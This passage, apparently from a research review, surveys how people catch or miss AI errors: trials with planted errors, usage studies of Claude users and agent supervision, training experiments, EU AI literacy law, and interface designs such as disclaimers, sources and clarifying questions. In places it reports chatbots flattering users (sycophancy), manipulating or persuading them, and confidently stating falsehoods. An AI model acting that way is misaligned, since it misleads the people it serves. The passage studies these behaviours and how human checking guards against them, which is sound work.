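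Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or quite small. The trial can't show which cue produced it. The planted errors may also have made the lights seem more useful than they would be in practice. An error that researchers insert into one model's advice is unlikely to appear in the other three models' advice, but models can make the same mistake on their own. A green light would then reassure a doctor who might otherwise have checked.

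Both trials included far more errors than a good chatbot would make. When half the advice is wrong, an attentive doctor may soon become suspicious. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but doctors might be more likely to miss each one because they would have had less reason to check the advice.

### How chatbot users differ from trained operators

Airline pilots hold licences, practise emergencies in simulators and fly aircraft whose functions are known in advance. Doctors are licensed and can judge medical advice better than most people. Drivers are licensed too, but usually have no training in their car's assistance system. Most chatbot users have no training in the tool and often know little about the subject they ask about. If trained doctors miss planted errors in medical advice, other users will probably miss more.

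Feedback also differs greatly. In the Berlin simulation, the warning light turned green a minute after a correct repair but stayed red after a wrong one, so participants soon learned of their mistakes. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a pension may not find out for years. Manzey and colleagues' second feedback loop, in which failures make people check more, hardly works with such a long delay.

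Checking was also much easier in the simulation than it usually is with a chatbot. For most faults, participants could confirm or reject the diagnosis by opening two to four readings, which contradicted a wrong one. Few chatbot answers can be settled by checking so few facts. When a check in the simulation required more work, participants with the most automated aid were more likely to leave part of it out. The Berlin experiments may therefore overstate how much failure training would help chatbot users.

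Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The warned group in Berlin received roughly the same message, and 80% of them overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. Exercises with planted errors would probably work better if people practised on the kind of task they do. An accountant could look for wrong figures in a chatbot's spreadsheet, and a nurse could look for a missing drug warning. Medical schools have begun to try something similar. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

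Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. General strategies are even more important for chatbot users, because a chatbot can fail on any subject they ask about. Bainbridge also warned against making a working system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors therefore belong in separate exercises, where nobody will act on a wrong answer. An employer or a school can organise these exercises, but someone using a chatbot alone cannot, because they would know where they had planted the errors.

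## Whether AI users grow safer with experience or teaching

Most people learn to use AI by using it, without formal teaching. In Anthropic's data, people who have used Claude for longer get better results and write better requests, but they show no more sign of checking its answers than newer users do. Short courses can help people write better requests and resist persuasion. The few experiments that measured whether training improves people's decisions with AI have mostly found little benefit.

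### Higher success among long-standing users

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample of a million conversations from February to compare newer users with those who had signed up at least six months earlier. Claude read each conversation and judged whether it had succeeded.

| Conversations compared | Gap in success rate, in favour of longer-standing users |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 percentage points |
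| Same narrowly defined task | About 3 points |
| Same task, with model, type of use and country also held constant | About 4 points |

Anthropic's summary gives the gap as a "10% higher success rate". This seems to be a relative figure, which would match a gap of five percentage points if newer users succeeded about half the time.

The comparison within tasks matters because longer-standing users use Claude for different things. They are seven percentage points more likely to use it for work, and their requests take more education to understand. If Claude is better at such tasks, these users would succeed more often even without extra skill. Comparing users on the same task, such as valuing a company, removes that advantage, and most of the gap in success remains.

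Learning by doing could explain the rest, since people may find out through practice which tasks suit Claude and how much detail to give it. But a cohort effect, a lasting difference between people who joined at different times, would produce the same gap. Early users may have been more technical from the start, and controlling for task and country does not remove differences between people doing the same task in the same country.

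Survivorship bias could also contribute, because people who get poor results are more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed in 75% of their conversations while the other half succeed in 55%, for an average of 65%. If 30 of the less successful people quit, the average among the rest is about 69%, although nobody has improved. Anthropic cannot see how the people who left would have done. Following the same users from sign-up would help separate these explanations, and Anthropic expects to do so more cleanly over time.

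Knowledge of the subject may matter more than time with the product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task and looked for firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. It found such evidence in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

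The ratings are partly circular. Claude judged expertise from the same transcripts, in part by who corrected whom, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Each rating also covers only one task. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert at a scripting task if they know exactly which rules the script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. A year of using Claude for one kind of work may therefore do little to make a person safer in another.

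### Better requests without more checking

Anthropic's Fluency Index had found fewer visible checks when Claude produced polished work. Anthropic later extended the index to more than 50,000 conversations, including some from Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. According to Anthropic's *Getting good at Claude*, users get better at asking over time. People who have used Claude longer give examples more often, set the style of the interaction more deliberately and describe more clearly the tone they want. However, users do not get better at checking with experience or with knowledge of the product's features.

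Anthropic gives no figures for either trend, so it is unclear how much requests improve or whether a small rise in checking would have shown up in the data. Experienced users may also check more in ways that leave no trace in the conversation. But Anthropic notes that looking at the output catches only visible errors, and a report that reads well can still cite the wrong source.

Differences in feedback probably explain why users get better at writing requests but not at catching errors. A vague request usually gets a visibly poor answer within seconds, so the user learns to add detail. Users get no such signal when they miss an error, so practice mainly teaches them to avoid the failures they notice.

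Success rates can therefore rise without users becoming safer. A model that rates success from a transcript may count a wrong answer as a success if the user thanks Claude and leaves. People who have used Claude longer also bring harder and more valuable work, so an error they miss may do more harm.

Under the harm formula, an experienced user can suffer more total harm than a new user despite getting fewer harmful outputs. Suppose a new user gets 10 harmful outputs in 100 conversations and catches 30% of them, missing seven. An experienced user who writes better prompts gets eight in 100 conversations and also catches 30%, missing 5.6 on average. If each error the experienced user misses does 50% more damage because the work is more important, their total harm is 8.4, compared with 7 for the new user.

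People's own accounts of their progress are more hopeful. For *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university and interviewed 14. In the survey, 4.5% were "dependent" users, who hand much of their thinking to the AI, and 34.3% were "strategic" users, who keep control of their ideas and evaluate what the AI returns. In interviews, students described moving from dependent towards strategic use as they gained experience. However, students may not want to admit to dependence, and their accounts of past habits relied on memory.

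Hossain also found a problem with how researchers measure good use. The strategic users scored lowest on the study's outcome questions because those questions asked how much AI had helped them achieve, and someone who deliberately limits what the AI does will score badly on such a scale. A company that judges its staff by how much they accomplish with AI could also mistake strategic use for poor use.

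Surveys of workers give little evidence that checking AI output has become normal after several years of chatbot use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. In a survey by EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI output. Neither survey breaks down its results by how long respondents had used AI.

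### Approving more and interrupting more

Experience also changes how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (the stretches of work Claude does between user messages), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

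On one reading, people relax their control as they get used to the agent, much as drivers in the IIHS studies took their hands off the wheel more often after a few weeks. The rise in interruptions does little to offset this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without stepping in.

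Many interruptions are not corrections. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% applies equally to new and experienced users, the rate of these context-or-correction interruptions rose only from about 1.6% of turns for new users to 2.9% for experienced ones.

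Anthropic prefers a second interpretation, that users learn to direct their supervision better. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who no longer has to answer dozens of harmless requests can pay more attention to the direction of the work. The planted command experiment also suggests that manual approval gave less protection than it seemed to, so users may lose little protection by giving it up.

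But part of the rise in interruptions could come from users turning approvals off. Users who approve actions by hand can refuse a bad one, but once they turn approvals off, they can stop it only by interrupting. They would then interrupt more even if they were no more vigilant. Interrupting also works less well than refusing when an action is quick and irreversible.

Anthropic mentions other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Software work is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before releasing it. Letting an agent work alone and checking the result may be reasonable for a programmer but not for someone who uses an agent to answer legal letters.

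The most experienced users in this study were unusually heavy users. The study covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use AI less often may never develop the same habits.

The study did not measure how many harmful actions got through at each level of experience, so it cannot show which of the two readings is correct. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could account for both changes, so these figures do not show which reading is correct either.

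### Training and wrong answers

An early experiment suggested that training can make AI users more prone to error on some tasks. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. AI improved their work on tasks that suited it. But on a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, about 84% of the consultants without AI succeeded, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the training.

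The difference between the two AI groups may be due to chance, but people who received the training clearly still did worse than they would have without AI. They needed to recognise that the AI's answer was wrong, and the training only taught them to ask. Newer models would probably solve the problem used in the experiment, but the experiment is still relevant wherever a user can't tell which tasks are beyond the current model.

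Explaining the limits of AI may not be enough either. In *Short-Term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations* (2025), researchers had some high school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time. Those who had read the text followed wrong recommendations about as often as the others, but rejected more of the right ones.

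Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested training users to deal with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items by their importance for survival in imagined emergencies, discussed each ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before training and twice after.

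All 60 participants watched a short video about AI and its tendency to agree with users. Then 28 of them learned five general rules for clear prompts, while the other 32 learned five ways to counter this sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

People's first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that were not among the experts' top choices. The more of these a person started with, the more appeared in GPT-4o's advice. People who most needed correction therefore got the worst advice, and their final answers were worse when GPT-4o repeated their errors.

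GPT-4o's odds of repeating a wrong item at exactly the same rank were about a quarter as high with people who had the sycophancy training as with those who had general training (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it was no less likely to repeat the item somewhere in its list, and the sycophancy training had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's final rankings.

The experiment compared two lessons and had no untrained group, so it does not show whether either lesson is better than none. With only 60 people, it could also have missed a moderate benefit. The result may have been weak partly because people had to leave their own views out of a conversation about those views. A model could be designed to form its own ranking before it sees the user's, so that nobody has to remember a rule.

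### A school workshop that changed behaviour

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging classroom result. Students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

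| | Workshop (76 students) | No workshop (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a suggested prompt that left out information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The students became more selective, rejecting more of the incomplete prompts, while the difference for complete prompts was small enough to be due to chance. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems. They had not practiced those problems in the workshop, so they were applying a general habit to new material. Practice may have made this workshop more effective than a text to read.

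The benefit is uncertain for several reasons. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and the researchers excluded 19 who did not finish it. Two days is too short to show whether the habit lasts, and scores on security quizzes fell back within months in some of the phishing studies.

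The test also covered an easier kind of error, because an incomplete prompt tends to produce a generic answer that a student can often recognise as unsatisfactory. It did not measure whether students would check facts against outside sources, notice that a chatbot was flattering them or decide against using AI at all. Those skills matter more in cases like the bromide poisoning.

### Training and resistance to persuasion

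A trial of a game called LLMimic shows that a lesson of about 15 minutes can change decisions. In the trial, reported in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), players took the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers and then chose the responses that would earn the highest reward. The game also taught them how a model can come to flatter or manipulate. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

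The 274 participants then each talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a charity donation, another tried to get money for no particular reason, and the third recommended hotels while promoting certain ones. LLMimic players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the comparison group. If half of the comparison group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The true effect could be much larger or close to nothing (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.35 to 0.96). Nobody paid real money.

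The game made players harder to persuade, whether the request came from the charity or from the chatbot that had no good reason to ask. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may build general resistance to both manipulation and legitimate persuasion. Someone like that might resist a fraud but also ignore good advice to see a doctor. There were some signs of discernment among people who agreed to pay, since players gave more to the charity and less to the other chatbot than the comparison group did, but these subgroups were small.

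The trial also shows why a literacy score is a poor measure of safety. Players rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. Yet people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, and the rise in literacy did not explain the game's effect. The game must have worked through something the questionnaire did not measure. In the French school, students' ratings of their own AI knowledge also did not reliably predict what they did or how well they scored. Fernandes and colleagues found that people with higher literacy scores judged their own performance less accurately.

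A course can therefore raise scores without preventing errors, or prevent some errors for reasons the scores don't measure. Employers would learn more about whether a course works by testing staff before it and again some months later, using planted mistakes as the Berlin experiments did.

Other recent studies mostly measure productivity or the quality of prompts. *Prompt Coach* (2026) describes an AI tutor that asks software developers questions about their prompts. The developers' average score for stating what the output should contain rose from 70 to 78. This is an improvement in prompting skill, but it doesn't show whether developers noticed more faults in the resulting code.

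*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people studied a technical subject on their own, with or without a language model. Access to the model improved performance on average, but people who were good at working with AI gained the most, while the least skilled gained little or did worse. Anand and Idan therefore recommend short training, but a gap between skilled and unskilled users does not show that a short course would close it. Giving people conceptual maps, which showed how the subject's ideas fit together, made their results more even. This suggests that a structured task can partly make up for a lack of skill.

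*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI when they also receive AI literacy training. In the Pakistani trial, trained doctors still scored worse when the AI's advice contained errors. These findings are compatible because training can help people gain more from correct advice without protecting them from wrong advice.

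### Decisions that software cannot see

The case for training is strongest for decisions people make outside the interface. A chatbot can ask a follow-up question only after someone has decided to consult it. It has no part in an employee's choice to paste a client's records into a personal account, and it can't detect whether anyone will review its summary before it goes to a judge.

Anthropic makes this argument for its own courses at Claude Academy. The courses teach learners to decide which tasks to hand to AI and which to keep, and to tell colleagues and customers how they used AI. For example, someone might let Claude explore a dataset but do the final checks themselves.

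Telling people that AI was used could improve safety without relying on the user's own skill, because it can prompt someone else to check the work. A manager may be more likely to check a forecast's assumptions if they know an AI produced it than if they think a trusted analyst did.

Training can also carry over from one product to another. A company can improve the defaults in its own software, but its users may also install an open-source agent with different defaults, such as OpenClaw. Someone who has learned never to give an agent the only copy of a file has some protection in both. This argument does not show that courses change decisions about delegation or disclosure, which none of the experiments above tested. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in teaching people to use its products.

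The main practical objection to teaching users is that lessons go out of date quickly. Anthropic reports that advice such as "describe your audience" has become less important with its newest models. Users once had to say that a document was for colleagues in a legal team, but Claude now asks about the audience when it needs to know. The company has therefore moved from teaching specific behaviours towards teaching broader attitudes, such as "verify in proportion to the stakes".

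The objection applies much more strongly to lessons in asking than to lessons in checking, because a model that asks for missing facts can still confidently make a false claim. If users learn to ask through practice and newer models ask for what they need, courses should spend most of their time on checking and limiting access. Anthropic advises organisations with little training time to concentrate on discernment. It has evidence that people do not develop this skill through use alone, but it has not published evidence that its lessons improve discernment.

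Broad attitudes also have weaknesses. People can check in proportion to the stakes only if they know the stakes, and the man who ate sodium bromide apparently did not. Another of the academy's maxims, "today's AI is the worst AI you'll ever use", may encourage people to keep experimenting, but it could also worsen complacency by leading them to trust the next version before they have any reason to.

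### The EU's AI literacy duty

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied to "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use them. The original text required both to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They had to consider each person's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people they would use the system on.

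The law defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition covers more than a questionnaire score measures, but the article sets no test of whether staff can catch an error.

An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced the AI Act's AI literacy duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament's amendments of March 2026 instead placed an explicit duty on providers and deployers, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* reports. The final version, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps a weaker duty. Organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that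 any individual reaches a particular level.

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the Commission and national governments to support organisations' efforts, especially those of smaller companies. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the change as a pragmatic adjustment that kept literacy mandatory.

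Lawmakers said that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and that data showed an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. A small bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements does not need the same programme as a hospital. But in that explanation lawmakers cited no data on whether the duty had reduced errors or harm. The new wording could also make the effect harder to judge, because an organisation can comply by offering a course even if nobody works more safely afterwards. The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health showed that such courses can achieve little when staff close the page as soon as it opens.

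Any effect of enforcement would be too recent to assess. National authorities gained formal powers to enforce the article only on 2 August 2026, according to Tarry Singh's *Europe's AI literacy deadline is ten weeks* (2026), six days after the weaker wording took effect. To separate the law's influence from training that companies would have offered anyway, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that are and are not subject to it.

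The duty also leaves out many of the people with the least support. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not count someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose as a deployer. An employer must therefore support the AI literacy of an accountant who uses a chatbot for work, but Article 4 does not require anyone to teach the same accountant before they ask it about their medicine at home.

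## Interface design that does part of the user's work

Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a medicine has usually had no training, so any help with asking and checking has to come from the product. That help ranges from a disclaimer, which leaves nearly all the work to the user, to a limit on what the system will do, which leaves very little. In most experiments, general disclaimers have barely changed what people do. Questions from the system and links to sources can do more, but an interface that seems more helpful can also lead people to check less.

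### Disclaimers

Medical answers from chatbots now seldom include a disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 questions based on common health searches, three times each, to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 and 0.97% of answers from 2025.

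The steepness of the fall depends partly on which models the researchers tested. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while one of Google's 2024 models still gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The count also leaves out any notice an app shows outside the answer and advice to see a doctor. Such advice may help a patient more than a statement about the model's qualifications. Still, all four 2025 models had disclaimer rates of about 2% or less.

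The researchers report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure does not fit their breakdown by model, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

Disclaimers were never common in some of the riskiest areas. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

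The decline matters less if disclaimers did not work in the first place. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which reviews how people respond to AI errors, describes this trial and reports that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed.

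More explicit warnings can change what people think of a chatbot without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that this could harm relationships and well-being.

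The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, but did not reliably change how right people felt or whether they meant to repair the relationship. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because the confidence intervals for how right people felt extended a little past the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

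A simple disclaimer did help on some questions in another experiment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. A reminder to verify the information made people better at telling when to follow the advice on the logic questions, but not on the jars. The researchers doubt that a fixed message would keep working for long, because people learn to ignore warnings they see all the time.

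A warning about a specific weakness seems more useful than a general one. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, people caught more errors when they read a description of where the AI tended to fail. A chatbot maker could warn users about known weaknesses, such as the voting deadlines that several chatbots got wrong in autumn 2026, but it would have to update the warnings for each new model.

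General disclaimers still appeal to companies because they cost almost nothing, but they may offer less legal protection than companies hope. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that a company may undermine its own disclaimer by advertising its system as reliable.

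### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A sign that a particular answer may be wrong is more useful to users than a notice that applies to every answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations and sources affect people's willingness to accept an answer. Its 308 American participants each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could click on the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

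| What Theta's answer included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a safety measure should. But when an answer had both an explanation and sources, most of the protection against wrong answers disappeared. In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

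The best design depends on how often the system is right. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right, and users behave as they did in the experiment. If the system showed only sources, users would end up with about 713 right answers and accept 34 wrong ones from the system. If it also gave explanations, they would end up with about 771 right answers and accept 38 wrong ones. A company that measured only overall accuracy would add the explanations, but for questions about drug doses, the few extra errors may matter more than the extra right answers.

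Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions helped, but most people missed them or accepted the answer anyway. Software could highlight such contradictions, as Kim and colleagues suggest, so that users would not have to find them.

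Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one in all four of the tasks that offered links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were offered sources but did not open any. The difference may arise because careful people are more likely to click. Nearly two thirds of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were mostly accurate.

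In real conversations, chatbots often give users no link for checking an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Among answers that made a claim or recommendation a user could check, 31.9% referred to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The true share with links is probably higher, because the saved records do not always keep them, and some of the conversations date back to 2023. Still, phrases such as "according to official guidance" can make an answer seem well supported without helping users check it.

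### Words and scores that express uncertainty

A chatbot can also state how sure it is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Impersonal statements of uncertainty worked less well.

This helps only if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong, and often it does not. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites work finding that models hedge frequently, but that their hedging does not reliably match their underlying certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also cites a study that found models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more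 severe or the user sounded anxious. If that holds for current chatbots, frightened users get less information about uncertainty than calm ones.

Better calibration would make these signals more useful. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Steyvers and colleagues brought a model's expressed confidence closer to its actual accuracy, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

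Giving users more detail about uncertainty is not necessarily safer. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no information about uncertainty. Others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. Participants could follow links and search the web.

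The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The scores for each step made people less likely to follow links and reduced the share of questions on which they searched the web from 34% to 25%. No version made people's final answers more accurate. One possible reason is that the scores came from the same model as the answers, and such scores are often too high. The coloured lights that helped doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues came from other models. People who see a diagram of the model's reasoning with a percentage beside each step may also feel that someone has already checked it.

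### Making people think first

Signals of doubt don't help users who skip over them. Cognitive forcing functions try to solve this by interrupting the user, for example by requiring a decision before the AI's answer appears. Users can then compare their own answer with the AI's, and if the two differ, they have a reason to think again.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions of this idea with an AI that gave advice about food, some of it wrong. In one version, people decided before seeing the advice and could then change their minds. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, though people still followed some bad advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance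 most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so such designs may be least effective for some of the users who rarely check the AI's advice.

In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants answered logic questions on their own before seeing an AI's advice, and still made many errors afterward. They got 36.0% of the questions right alone and 46.1% after seeing the advice, half of which was wrong. They would have got 62.1% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it. Because everyone answered first, the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done without that step.

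The same researchers also tested advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the conclusion themselves. On the logic questions, participants became more likely to keep their own answers when the AI was wrong. They also tended to make less use of good advice, though that difference could be due to chance, and they took significantly longer. Shading uncertain words had a similar effect on the logic questions and lowered people's opinion of the advice. Both changes mostly reduced reliance overall instead of helping people choose when to rely on the AI.

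Lower reliance is an acceptable tradeoff for a question about medicine but not for a recipe. A 20-second pause on each of 30 questions a day would take ten minutes of a user's time, most of it spent on correct answers. Products could reserve pauses for riskier moments. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often pasted in whole paragraphs and started without reading the task properly. A chatbot could ask for a check when someone copies a long passage of medical or legal advice, though the study did not test this.

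### When friction sends people elsewhere

Users who dislike a pause can switch to a product without one, which may undo the benefit. Suppose a pause cuts the errors that users miss from 10 to 6 per 1,000 questions. If half the users then move to a rival product where they miss 15, the average across all users is 10.5, slightly worse than before.

No one knows how many people would switch. Buçinca and colleagues measured ratings during a single study, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how likely they were to use the chatbot again. The stronger warnings in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment lowered that stated likelihood by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, a small change that might still worry a company with hundreds of millions of users. Stated intentions also tend to differ from what people do, especially when a chatbot already has their history and files.

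A company usually learns quickly if a pause in its interface makes people leave, but it may never learn that a customer acted on a wrong answer. Competition therefore tends to push companies to remove pauses, even those that make users safer. A rule covering every product would reduce this pressure, but regulators would first need better evidence about which pauses help, and for which questions.

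Users like some extra steps, however. In a small Google study of people with real health questions, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering, rather than one that answered at once.

### Google's Wayfinding assistant

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used that study and three later ones to develop a health assistant called Wayfinding AI. It asks users for missing facts, so they need less skill in asking questions. Participants in the first study compared it to talking with a doctor, and one liked not having to work out how much information to give.

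The second study, with 11 people, went less well. The assistant now gave an immediate answer along with its questions, and only one participant answered the questions directly. The others often did not notice them in the long paragraphs or did not think they mattered. One took them for "rhetorical questions." Participants still said they valued long, thorough answers, so a company that followed their stated preferences could have made the assistant worse at collecting the facts it needed.

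The researchers then separated the two parts, with the conversation and the assistant's questions in the left column and the best answer so far on the right. Users can read the answer and still see the questions. In a third study, six of 12 people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column, which they found simpler.

In the final study, 130 people used both the two-column Wayfinding AI and an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. They spent at least three minutes with each on a health question of their own. In the conversations participants shared, the first reply contained a specific clarifying question in 88% of cases with Wayfinding AI and 8% with ordinary Gemini. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with Gemini.

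Participants rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better suited to their situation, and its questions as more relevant. But when they compared the two systems directly, they had no clear preference about which was easier to use or which they would choose next time. The study measured people's opinions and how the conversations went, but not whether participants reached the right conclusion about their health, so it does not show that anyone made a better decision. The researchers also changed the layout and the questioning together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed.

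More complete information should improve the advice. In the Oxford trial, models did far better with the full facts than with what users told them. But that benefit could shrink if people who have answered a series of questions trust the reply more.

### How questions can reduce checking

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that this can happen. They gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Each task listed three firm requirements, and everyone sent the assistant the same prewritten request. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one.

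| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
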